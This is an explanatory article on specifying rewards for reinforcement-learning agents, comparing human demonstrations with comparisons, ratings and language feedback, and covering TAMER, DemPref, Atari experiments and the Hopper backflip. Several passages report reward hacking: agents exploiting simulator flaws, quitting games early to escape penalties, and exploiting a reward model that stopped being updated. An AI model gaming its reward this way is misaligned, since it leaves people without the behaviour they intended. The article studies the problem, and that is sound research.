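# Specifying Reward with Human Feedback When Demonstrations Are Costly

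## Rewards, demonstrations and cheaper human signals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. For example, an agent might control a robot arm that has to clean a kitchen table. Several times a second, the agent receives an observation (a camera image and the angles of the arm's joints) and takes an action (a small movement of those joints). Its policy is the rule that picks each action, today usually a neural network. A trajectory is the ordered record of observations and actions from one attempt. The reward function assigns a number to each step, such as one point for putting a crumb in the bin or minus fifty for breaking a glass.

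Training adjusts the policy so that the total over a trajectory grows large. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write this total, the return of a trajectory $\tau$, as

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h)$$

Here $s_h$ is the state of the world at step $h$, $a_h$ is the action at that step and $H$ is the number of steps. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The best policy has the highest average return across the different places the arm might start and the different ways the crumbs might roll. The rewards are the only part of the formula that represents what the table's owner wants, so if they are wrong, a better learning algorithm only makes the arm better at the wrong task.

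Somebody has to write those numbers down, which is difficult for a task like cleaning a table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) uses the same example, along with scrambling an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and no sensor directly measures whether the table is clean. A programmer might count the dirty pixels in the camera image, but an arm that drags a tray over the stain would then score as well as one that wipes it. The reward the programmer wrote differs from the intended reward, which would rank behaviour as a person wants. Researchers use the term reward hacking for behaviour that scores highly on the reward in use but fails the intention behind it. Kaufmann and colleagues collect recorded cases, including agents that exploited flaws in a simulator and agents that quit a game early to escape negative rewards.

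More careful programming helps only up to a point. A single reward at the end, for a clean table, is harder to cheat, but an untrained arm will move at random for a very long time before it earns one. Designers therefore add partial credit, but Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this often rewards behaviour that merely tends to accompany success. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) says that good design also takes a lot of knowledge about the task, because the choice of reward affects how learning progresses as well as what the agent ends up doing. Some of the numbers are also close to arbitrary. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of medicine, where somebody must assign a number to a patient's death and can find out how that number affects the policy only by trial and error.

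### Two uses of a demonstration

People usually get around the problem by showing the robot what to do. A demonstration is a trajectory in which a person performs the task, for instance by steering the arm by remote control, so that the agent can learn from it.

Imitation learning copies the person's actions. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the person's action from each recorded observation, without any reward. The policy can do poorly when the arm is in a situation that the demonstrations don't cover. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) attributes this weakness to a lack of planning, because a cloned policy cannot work out where its actions lead.

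Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that an expert's actions serve. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) describes a version in which a programmer first chooses features of a situation, such as a vehicle's speed or whether it has bumped into a pedestrian. The reward is a weighted sum of these features. The algorithm starts with initial weights and computes the best policy for them. It then changes the weights so that the expert's trajectory earns more than that policy, and repeats the two steps until the fit is close enough. Because the result is a reward function, the agent can keep practising in situations that nobody demonstrated.

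Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward that is equal everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, so the algorithms must look for a reward under which the expert's actions beat the alternatives by some margin. This rules out the constant reward but leaves many others. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that demonstrations do not, in general, determine the reward robustly.

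Both methods also need somebody who can do the task. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, give two examples where this is a problem. Only a trained pilot can fly a simulated helicopter well enough to demonstrate it, and a team of robots can have more moving parts than one person can control through a simple interface. Even a single robot arm is slow to steer from a console, and a mistake usually means starting again.

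The robot's body can be an obstacle to demonstration too. A person's joints do not correspond well to those of a machine with six legs or a gripper for a hand. Swarm robotics, in which many small and unreliable robots work together, is the extreme case. A person can hardly demonstrate the behaviour of one robot in a swarm, and as Akrour and colleagues noted in 2011, usually nobody knows what the single robot ought to do. They compare the problem to designing the behaviour of an ant so that the colony does its work.

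Demonstrations are also limited by the demonstrator's ability. A policy that mimics an expert well will perform about as well as the expert, and Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, consider it impossible for imitation to do significantly better. Inverse reinforcement learning is less limited, since an agent may serve the inferred reward better than the expert did, though Kaufmann and colleagues judge that it struggles to do so. They add that people, however skilled, often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine; a driver who tailgates, for example, may still want a car that keeps its distance.

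### Judging without doing

People can often recognise or describe behaviour that they cannot perform, and the alternative relies on this. Someone who has never done a backflip can tell a good one from a bad one, and can ask for one in a few words.

*Deep TAMER* (2017) directly tested whether people can use feedback to teach an agent what they cannot demonstrate. Nine people watched an agent play an Atari bowling game and gave it feedback for 15 minutes. All nine agents learned to play, and six played better than their trainers. Two standard algorithms that learned from the game's own score made no progress in the same time. The study is small, with nine trainers and one game, but it isolates the question, since the six trainers whose agents outplayed them could not have demonstrated play at that level.

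Knox and Stone claimed the advantage only for cases where a person can judge the overall quality of the behaviour. That condition matters because some of what counts can't be seen. For example, the built-in rewards of a common set of simulated robots include a penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. People can't see torques in a video, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* removed the penalty before asking people to judge the robots.

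People can express a judgement or a wish in several ways. In the table below, the annotator is the person who gives the feedback, and a clip is a short piece of a trajectory.

| Signal | What the annotator does | Example with the table-cleaning arm |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Chooses the better of two clips | Picks the clip in which the cloth reaches the table's edge |
| Rating | Scores one piece of behaviour by itself | Presses "good" when the arm moves the glass before wiping |
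| Correction | Improves part of the agent's attempt | Bends the arm's path so that it clears the glass |
| Written description | States the goal in advance | "Wipe the whole table and leave the glass standing" |
| Language feedback | Comments on an attempt | "You missed the far corner" |

Akrour and colleagues (2014) ordered four kinds of human input by the expertise they require. Assigning a reward to every state requires the most, followed by demonstrating the task, correcting an attempt, and ranking two attempts. Their example of correction is a system by Jain and colleagues (2013), in which an expert could either re-rank the paths a robot suggested or refine a path directly.

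Feedback that is easy to give tends to carry little information. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that comparisons yield a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. A rating can carry more, since it may express how good something is, but the annotator has to supply the standard, whereas in a comparison the other clip serves as the standard. Knox and Stone suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so that they approve of an action in the first minute and disapprove of it in the tenth.

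Language is the richest of these channels but was long the least practical. When Knox and Stone reviewed the field in 2009, many systems that accepted advice required people to write it in a scripting or programming language. Large language models have since removed that barrier. A language model can turn a written goal into reward code, and a vision-language model, trained on images or video together with text, can score how well a clip matches a sentence. Knox and Stone also raised an objection that still holds, which is that a trainer sometimes knows whether the agent did well or badly but not why, and can then give only a yes or no.

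An agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, too many for a person to score every step. The standard solution is to train a neural network, called a reward model, on a small amount of human feedback to predict the intended reward. The agent is then trained on the rewards this model predicts. In the experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, people judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, so most of the reward it learned from was the model's extrapolation.

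### From TAMER to deep networks

In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) proposed one of the first general methods for training an agent on human approval alone, and their 2009 paper tested it with people. A trainer watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) summarises the method's assumption that the trainer has an internal function $H(s,a)$ that maps an action in a state to $-1$, $0$ or $+1$. The agent learns an estimate of $H$ and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Unlike a reinforcement learner, which adds up future reward, it does not add up future approval, because the trainer has presumably already considered where the action leads.

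In Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a trainer to press a key for each action. Knox and Stone therefore spread each key press over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds before it. Four of the nineteen Mountain Car trainers had no background in computer science, and their agents did at least as well as the others. In Tetris, agents with human trainers cleared about 66 lines a game by their third game. Search methods with no trainer learned nothing in their first 500 games but went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines.

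Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag started using comparisons in their work on swarm robotics. In their 2011 method, the robot performs a policy and the expert ranks it against earlier ones. An algorithm fits a score to the rankings, the robot searches for a new policy that scores well and differs from those already shown, and the cycle repeats. The score was a weighted sum of the time the robot spent in each of its typical combinations of sensor and motor readings, so the researchers did not have to choose features by hand. The following year, Akrour and colleagues improved how the algorithm chose which policy to show next, and about two dozen rankings were enough on two benchmark problems. By 2014 they were also modelling the user's mistakes, and could teach a 58-centimetre humanoid robot to reach a target pose, such as a raised hand, with 10 to 24 judgements.

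Whole performances are tiring to watch and hard to rank. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli instead asked an expert to compare pairs of short trajectories that began in the same state. The expert was a program with access to a near-optimal policy, so the results are better evidence about the algorithm than about people.

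These tasks were all small, with a few dimensions or a short list of features. In 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* combined the approach of Akrour and colleagues with short clips like those of Wilson and colleagues, and replaced the weighted sums with neural networks. Its agents learned Atari games from the screen image and controlled simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. One of those robots learned a backflip from less than an hour of human answers. The same year, *Deep TAMER* also used neural networks, to learn from approval and disapproval. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came into use only around 2021 and 2022, when developers of language models adopted the method.

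## Deciding whether feedback can replace demonstrations

The choice between demonstrations and feedback depends on four questions. Can anyone perform the task well enough to be worth copying? Can a person tell good behaviour from bad by watching it? Can a person describe the goal in terms that match what the agent perceives? Will the agent ever do anything worth picking out when it practises by itself? The last question is easy to overlook, but some of the clearest failures of feedback occur when the answer is no.

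### When people can do the task

People who can do a task may still demonstrate it poorly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used Reddit posts whose writers had added short summaries. A language model trained to imitate these summaries copies the careless ones along with the good ones, and its training does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms. The researchers therefore also paid people to pick the better of two summaries, trained a reward model on their choices, and used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write summaries with higher predicted reward.

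Annotators preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the Reddit writers' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the writers, the figure was 43%. Part of the advantage came from length, because feedback training made the models' summaries longer. For the larger of the two feedback-trained models, with 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between feedback and imitation. Its summaries were still preferred to the writers' about 65% of the time after correcting for length.

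The result does not show that comparisons can replace demonstrations, because the feedback-trained models started from a model that had already learned to imitate the demonstration summaries. Those summaries also came free from a website, while the comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work. A fairer test would have paid skilled writers to spend the same hours writing good summaries. Stiennon and colleagues say the cost of their own data kept them from running that test.

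OpenAI used the same order, written demonstrations first and comparisons second, for its InstructGPT models in 2022, and this became the usual method for training language-model assistants. Later researchers looked for ways to use less human labour. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a model rewrote its summaries using people's written comments and then trained on the best rewrites. With only 100 comments, it produced summaries that evaluators preferred to human ones 51% of the time (±5 points), compared with 44% when it trained on its first attempts without the comments. Where human answers are hard to collect at scale, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues recommend letting an AI model give the feedback under limited human guidance, in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025).

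### What people can see and what they can name

Summaries are easy to judge because annotators can see the whole text, whereas a clip of a game or a robot shows much less. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, contractors compared clips of one to two seconds, including some from Q\*bert, a game in which a character hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its tiles. Agents trained on the contractors' answers never got past the first level, possibly because such short clips were confusing. Ibarz and colleagues later found that people's answers in this game missed fine distinctions, such as whether the character had covered one tile or two. Over longer stretches of play, though, the learned reward followed the score quite well. A few dozen trial comparisons are a quick way to find out whether annotators can see enough to judge.

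Collecting feedback on a physical machine also means letting it behave badly so that people can reject the behaviour. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) asked people how a robot arm should carry a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. It showed them the options in simulation because arbitrary movements are unsafe on a real arm. A safety filter would remove the danger but also the bad examples, and a reward model trained without those gives too much reward to behaviour that people reject. A team with a robot but no simulator may therefore find demonstrations easier to collect safely than feedback.

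A written description removes the need to watch anything, but it makes a different demand on the teacher. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared descriptions with demonstrations using pairs of people playing an online game. A hidden rule, such as "blue is good" or a more complicated mix of colour, shape and filling, decided which coloured shapes on the screen earned a point and which lost one. One player, the teacher, could see these values and either sent chat messages or replayed the level while the other player watched. After ten rounds, the learner had to say which of the eight possible objects were good.

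Among 208 pairs, messages conveyed the rule better than demonstrations, and their advantage grew as the rule became more complicated. Learners who could only watch tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. In a second experiment, with 284 pairs, the researchers hid the colours and shapes from some of the teachers, who could see only where the good objects were. Their messages became much less useful, while demonstrations worked about as well as before. Most of the demonstrating teachers simply played as well as they could, which was easy for them and required no shared vocabulary, but their learners struggled to infer the more complicated rule from the play.

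The learners were people, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to machines, though the condition for success probably does. A table-cleaning arm can follow "Leave the glass standing" only if its camera and software can pick out a glass. The game also used logical rules, and Sumers and colleagues point out that people often teach physical skills, such as dance, sport and welding, by showing them.

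Metz and colleagues compared more kinds of signal, using a program in place of the person. They simulated six types of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and highway driving:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons
- demonstrations
- corrections
- descriptions, each of which gave a score to a whole group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons between two such groups

The two kinds of descriptive feedback generally produced the best agents, and descriptions held up better than the other types when the researchers added errors. Demonstrations did best in one task, a simulated swimmer. Other types matched or beat ordinary comparisons, the usual choice, across the environments.

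These results are better evidence of how much information each type of feedback contains than of which type to collect. Each "description" was a number attached to a cluster of data, which the researchers acknowledge is hard to get from a person. The simulated demonstrations came from agents that had already mastered the task. The experiments used the same number of items for each type, about 10,000, although a person would need far longer to give 10,000 demonstrations than 10,000 comparisons.

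### Whether the agent does anything worth judging

If a task needs a long run of correct moves before anything good happens, every clip of an untrained agent shows a failure. An annotator will mark any two of these clips as equal, so even many comparisons teach the reward model almost nothing and give the agent no signal to change its behavior.

Ibarz and colleagues measured how much this matters by training agents on nine Atari games in four ways. The first agents only imitated an expert game tester, and the second learned only from comparisons. The third first imitated the expert, then learned from comparisons of their own clips while the demonstrations stayed in their training data. The fourth did the same but also learned from extra comparisons that required no human time, in which a program paired clips of the agent's early attempts with clips of the expert and marked the expert's as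 better. An annotator had to answer between 1,133 and 6,800 comparisons. In most runs the annotator was a program that read the game's score, which let the researchers run many trials.

Agents that combined comparisons with demonstrations beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, and in six of the nine games even the fewest comparisons were enough. The effect of adding demonstrations to comparisons varied more from game to game. In the table, the length of the expert's play is calculated from the number of recorded steps, at 15 steps per second.

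| Game | Recorded expert play | Effect of adding demonstrations to comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 20 minutes | No progress without them |
| Private Eye | 12 minutes | No progress without them |
| Hero | 37 minutes | Large gain |
| Q\*bert | 84 minutes | Large gain |
| Beamrider | 43 minutes | No significant effect |
| Breakout | 12 minutes | No significant effect |
| Pong | 20 minutes | No significant effect |
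| Seaquest | 64 minutes | Possibly harmful |
| Enduro | 47 minutes | Harmful |

Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so a large share of the clip pairs were ties. Demonstrations got the agents started in both games but did not bring them to expert level. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with demonstrations and comparisons scored about 3,000, while the expert averaged 33,220. The same learning algorithm reached only about 4,640 with demonstrations and the game's real score, so most of the shortfall came from the algorithms of 2018 rather than the feedback.

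Enduro, a racing game, shows the opposite problem. The expert was not very good and averaged 641 points. Agents that learned from comparisons alone reached about 1,600, while agents that also had the expert's play and the automatic comparisons reached about 1,200. Training kept pulling this second group towards the expert's way of playing even after they had surpassed the expert's score.

An annotator can sometimes lead the agent towards the goal by rewarding small steps. In the 2017 experiments, an agent learning from Enduro's real score rarely managed to pass another car by chance. Human annotators favoured any progress towards passing one, and their agents outperformed those trained on the real score. Similar attempts backfired in the experiments of Ibarz and colleagues. Annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction, and the resulting reward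 trapped it in repetitive behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge they also marked down every death, which the game does not penalise, and the agent became passive. Rewarding small steps probably works best when each step visibly brings the agent closer to the goal, as catching up with a car does. It is riskier in a game where the agent must get past things that can kill its character.

### What an hour of a person's time buys

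Short clips are quick to compare. Ibarz and colleagues counted 750 comparisons an hour. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*), and less if the choice is predictable. An hour of comparisons therefore yields at most 750 bits, which is consistent with the estimate of a few hundred.

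At that speed, the full set of 6,800 comparisons takes about nine hours:

$$\frac{6800 \text{ comparisons}}{750 \text{ comparisons per hour}} \approx 9.1 \text{ hours}$$

The expert's recorded play took 12 to 84 minutes per game. In Q\*bert, where it took longest, an agent with the demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than an agent with all 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. The first agent required 2.9 hours of human time (1.4 of play and 1.5 of comparing), and the second required 9.1 hours. Ibarz and colleagues found that, across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

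However, hours of demonstration and hours of feedback are not directly comparable. An expert game tester gave the demonstrations, and the recorded minutes exclude the time the tester had spent learning to play. The annotators in the human trials were contractors with no background in reinforcement learning. If experts are scarce, 84 minutes with one may be harder to arrange than nine hours with contractors.

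Demonstrations are also easier to schedule, because a person can record them in one sitting before training starts. Comparisons work best when annotators provide them throughout training, and some agents learned to exploit the reward model once the researchers stopped updating it. In the human trials, annotators received a new batch of clips about every six hours. At that pace, a full run lasts around ten days, and the nine hours of work have to be spread across that period.

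Human comparisons were already cheap by 2017. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* estimated that 5,000 comparisons took five hours, which cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. A day of computing for the same experiment cost about $25. The paper concluded that there was little left to gain from reducing the number of comparisons, since computing already cost nearly as much as human labour. That conclusion depends on who can judge the clips and what they are paid. If only a specialist at $200 an hour could judge the behaviour, the same five hours would cost $1,000.

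Comparing longer material also takes more time. Stiennon and colleagues' dataset has 64,832 comparisons of summaries. If the "thousands" of hours they report means at least 2,000, their annotators made at most about 32 comparisons an hour, compared with 750 for the Atari clips.

The burden includes effort and frustration as well as time. Merker and colleagues had 12 people fill in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six scales that include physical demand, mental demand and frustration. They compared the answers with those of 12 other people who had taught a robot in an earlier study by guiding its arm by hand.

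| Scale (higher is more demanding) | Answering comparisons | Guiding the arm | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

Only the difference in physical demand is large enough to rule out chance with any confidence. The overall score is the average of the six scales, and physical demand alone accounts for about two thirds of the overall gap. Comparing clips is clearly less physically demanding than giving demonstrations, but the study provides little evidence that it is less mentally demanding.

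Even the physical result needs some care, since the two groups were different people in different studies. The scores for comparisons also come only from sessions in which the robot explained what it was unsure about. Those explanations lowered the workload considerably, so comparisons without them would probably have scored worse. In this method, the robot's questions follow earlier teaching, usually demonstrations, so the study measures the effort of that second stage, not the effort of replacing demonstrations completely.

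In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) had 15 participants use two systems to teach a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. With one system, each participant gave five demonstrations by steering the arm from a keyboard. With the other, DemPref, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these amounts because they led to similar accuracy with a simulated user. Participants then watched the robot act on each learned reward.

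Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better and preferred to use that system in future (p = 0.0201 for both), but they did not rate it as significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). Many had struggled to steer the arm, but they also had to wait about 45 seconds for the computer to generate each question, or about 11 minutes for 15 questions. One participant also found it hard to tell what the questions were meant to find out. The delay came from the software of the time rather than from comparisons themselves, but it shows that the number of questions can be a poor measure of a person's effort.

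In several cases, the rewards inferred from five demonstrations put too much weight on avoiding the block. When the researchers tested the robot with the block closer to the robot than before, it did not try to reach the goal, because the penalty for going near the block outweighed the reward for reaching the goal.

### When to use both

Combining demonstrations with comparisons makes most sense when someone can give at least one passable demonstration and the agent is unlikely to find the right behaviour unaided. The demonstration narrows the range of plausible rewards, and comparisons then correct errors in its details.

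DemPref does this with a reward that is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the goal and the height of the hand. Let $F_i$ be the list of feature totals over the $i$-th of $n$ demonstrations, and $w$ the unknown weights, so that $w \cdot F_i$ is the reward that this demonstration earns. After the demonstrations, the probability of a set of weights is proportional to

$$e^{\beta \, w \cdot (F_1 + F_2 + \dots + F_n)}$$

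Before the demonstrations, all weights up to a fixed overall size are equally likely. The demonstrations make weights that give them a high reward more probable. The number $\beta$ sets how much the robot should trust the demonstrator, and a small value leaves the probabilities nearly even. Each answer to a comparison then updates the probabilities again.

In simulation, one demonstration plus ten comparisons gave the accuracy that took 30 comparisons without a demonstration in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 in a reaching task. More demonstrations were not always better. Three did better than one in the landing task and, at first, in the driving task, but worse in the reaching task, where good demonstrations are hard to produce. This is because every demonstration adds to the sum in the formula and makes the robot more certain, even when all of them point to the wrong weights.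 Ibarz and colleagues likewise found that a fifth of their demonstrations, typically a single game, already helped significantly, and that half of them worked about as well as the full set.

The demonstrations should come before the feedback. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this order yields the most information in their setting. The robot can choose better questions once it has a rough estimate of what the person wants, while a demonstration is the same whenever the person gives it. *Show or Tell?*, a 2020 study that predates the similarly titled paper by Sumers and colleagues, suggests a similar order for language, with demonstrations of the general behaviour followed by specific verbal corrections.

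Deciding how long the demonstrations should keep their influence is harder. Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the part of training that favours the expert's actions. This improved results in Enduro, where the expert was weak, but lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still needed the guidance. The automatic comparisons, which always marked the expert's play as better than the agent's, had a similar drawback. They helped in games that are hard to explore, including Private Eye, where without them, comparisons of the agent's own clips had made the agent perform much worse than pure imitation did. They lowered results in Breakout because the expert had not used the game's best strategy, tunnelling behind the wall of bricks.

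Combining more types of feedback does not reliably help. When Metz and colleagues averaged the rewards learned from all six of their feedback types, the result matched the best single type for one simulated robot but was no better than the average single type for another.

Comparisons alone are the better choice when the agent easily finds useful behaviour by chance and the available demonstrator performs below the level people want. When nobody can demonstrate the task, comparisons are the only option of the two. In either case, Bıyık and colleagues suggest that the robot should stop asking once the next answer is worth less than the effort of giving it.

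## Training an agent from comparisons, start to finish

Much of the later work on comparisons builds on a procedure that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. It requires no demonstrations and no access to a built-in score. One cycle has five steps:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a program records its observations and actions.
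2. The program cuts clips of one to two seconds from the recordings and pairs them up, favouring pairs about which the reward model is uncertain.
3. An annotator watches the two clips side by side and clicks "left is better", "right is better", "tie" or "can't tell".
4. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model so that the preferred clip in each pair tends to get the higher total reward.
5. The agent practises on the rewards that the updated model predicts, and the cycle repeats.

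All the steps run at the same time, so the agent practises on the latest reward model while people compare more clips. Because the reward keeps changing during training, the researchers used policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy in small steps and had worked with changing rewards in earlier research. For simulated robots, they also added a small bonus for varied actions, because an agent that settles into one behaviour early may never try another that a later reward model would score highly.

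When a person marks two clips as a tie, the reward model is trained to treat them as equally good, but the program throws away any pair marked "can't tell". In a task where a robot must balance a pendulum, two clips of a fallen pendulum are a tie, but "can't tell" is the right choice if a pendulum has swung off the screen. People can need these buttons often when clips look alike. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) asked five people which of two walking robots was closer to a target posture, and the five people could not decide on around 60% of the most similar pairs.

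### Clips, instructions and timing

An annotator needs a moment to work out what is happening in any clip, so very short clips save little time. Once clips were long enough, judging time grew roughly in proportion to their length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips in that range, and their contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. Longer clips improved the reward model more per answer but less per frame. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives another reason to keep clips short, since comparing whole trajectories makes it harder to learn which moments deserved the credit. The 2017 experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had collected on whole trajectories, but took less than ten times as much human time.

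Contractors read one or two sentences about each task. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the first priority was that its centre should move to the right, and height decided between clips that were roughly equal. For Atari games, contractors first had to play the game for five minutes, because a short clip often doesn't show what the game is about. The researchers asked them to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore, for instance, how many lives the agent had left. The reward model learns from the clip alone, so an answer based on anything else would add noise.

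These instructions nearly spell out the built-in reward. The benchmark results are therefore good evidence that comparisons can convey a goal somebody has already worked out, but weaker evidence that they can convey one people have not yet put into words.

The timing of the answers matters as well. Before the agent started to learn, annotators compared clips of its random behaviour. In the Atari games, the researchers also trained the reward model on these first answers before letting the agent use it, since an agent that follows an untrained reward model may pick up bad habits that it never loses. From then on, annotators answered fewer and fewer questions. After $T$ frames of training, the rate was proportional to

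$$\frac{T_0}{T + T_0}$$

where $T_0$ was 2 million frames for the robots and 5 million for the games. In an Atari game, the rate therefore fell to half after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. Early answers give the agent a sensible reward to start with, and later ones cover behaviour that it could not produce at first. The Atari reward model also trained on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that a large stock of old ones would not drown out the new. With human annotators the schedule was only approximate, because contractors worked at uneven rates.

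| Setting | Robot tasks | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Clip length | 1.5 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Answers about random behaviour | 175 | 500 |
| Frames until the answer rate halves | 2 million | 5 million |
| Standard deviation of predicted rewards | 1 | 0.05 |

The last row of the table concerns reward normalisation. A comparison shows which of two clips should have the larger total reward, but not what the totals should be. If a reward model gives two clips totals of 3 and 5, adding 100 to both or multiplying both by ten leaves the same clip ahead. Learning algorithms are sensitive to the size of rewards, however, so the researchers shifted the predictions to an average of zero and rescaled them to a constant spread. This let them keep the learning settings that already worked with the games' real scores.

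### Removing hidden hints

Atari games display the score on the screen, so even when the agent has no access to the score, a reward model that takes the screen image as input could learn to read the digits instead of judging the play. To prevent this, the researchers covered the score with a black rectangle in all seven games. They also covered the enemy ship count in Beamrider and the speedometer in Enduro.

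Ending an episode early is a less obvious hint. In the standard versions of some robot tasks, the episode stops when the robot falls over. An agent collecting positive rewards then loses all later ones, so it can learn to stay upright even if no annotator ever prefers an upright robot. The researchers let these episodes continue and instead added a penalty for falling to the hidden score, so the agents had to learn from the comparisons that falling was bad. In the Atari games, they stopped telling the agent when it lost a life or a game ended.

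Removing hints makes the experiment fair but also makes the task harder. Someone who just wants a working robot has no reason to discard a reliable signal that it has fallen.

Annotators can receive hints too. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, had five volunteers answer 400 comparisons of a simulated arm opening a window, 20 every 10,000 steps. The screen showed each clip's true total reward above the animation as a "soft reference". The agent learned faster than one trained with an earlier method, but seeing the totals may have helped the volunteers make fewer mistakes than people who had only the video.

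### Results on robots and games

To measure success, the researchers compared agents on the built-in scores that they had hidden during training. They also trained agents on answers from a program that always chose the clip with the higher score, to separate the method's limits from human mistakes.

On the eight robot tasks, training with 700 answers nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, though it was less stable. Human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, depending on the task. Agents trained with 1,400 of the program's answers did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the reward model had learned to assign reward to behaviour that usually comes before success, which makes the reward easier to learn from.

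People did better than the program in Ant, where a four-legged robot has to run to the right. Contractors had instructions to prefer an upright robot, and to consider speed only if both robots or neither were upright. The built-in reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less.

The Atari games were harder. Even with the program's answers, agents improved a lot in Breakout and Space Invaders but never matched ordinary reinforcement learning. In most games, 5,500 human answers worked about as well as 5,500 from the program or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 from the program. Contractors made mistakes and disagreed with one another. They also answered in bursts, so many of their answers covered only a narrow range of situations.

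Human feedback helped most in Enduro, where annotators rewarded progress towards passing a car. The agent trained on their feedback beat a similar learning algorithm trained on the real score, but only matched DQN, a different algorithm trained on the same score. The feedback therefore gave an advantage over a learner that explored poorly, and a better learner could do as well using the score alone.

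Human answers failed in Q\*bert, but the program's answers eventually brought an agent close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning. The procedure can therefore learn this game, and the failure more likely happened because people couldn't make out enough in 1.7 seconds of play. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) also lists Breakout as a game where the system did not work at all, a harsher verdict than the original paper's.

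The human results come from a single run per task, while the other curves average three or five runs. One of the researchers, rather than a contractor, gave the answers for two of the robot tasks. Small differences on a single task between the results from human answers and those from program answers therefore mean little.

### The backflip

None of these benchmarks needed human feedback, since each already had a score. To test the method on a goal that had no score, the researchers taught Hopper to do backflips. Hopper is a chain of rigid segments with a single foot, and its standard task is to hop forwards.

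The robot started with random movements. One of the researchers repeatedly watched two clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip, though at first the better clip was only slightly better than random movement. The reward model was trained on these choices, and the robot practised to increase the reward it predicted. As the robot improved, the comparisons shifted to clips for which the model's predictions were least certain. After 900 comparisons, the robot could consistently flip backwards, land upright and repeat the flip.

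The answers took less than an hour of human time. Meanwhile, the simulator ran much faster than real time, giving the robot about 70 hours of experience. The 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips add up to 45 minutes of video, or about 1% of that experience.

For comparison, the team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives in full:

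$$r = b\,(1 + 0.3h + 0.1v + 0.05s)$$

Here $b$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ is the robot's height and $s$ is its backward speed. The term $v$ is large when the motors push the joints in the direction they are already moving. The formula produced a backflip, but a much less elegant one. It rewards spinning backwards, especially high in the air, but has no term for the landing. An annotator can account for the landing by preferring clips in which the robot lands well.

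The comparison of times somewhat favors the feedback because it omits the work of building the system that collected the answers. The people who judged the result had also designed the method and trained the robot. Still, the videos show a clear backflip, and it is hard to see how the robot could have learned one without the answers.

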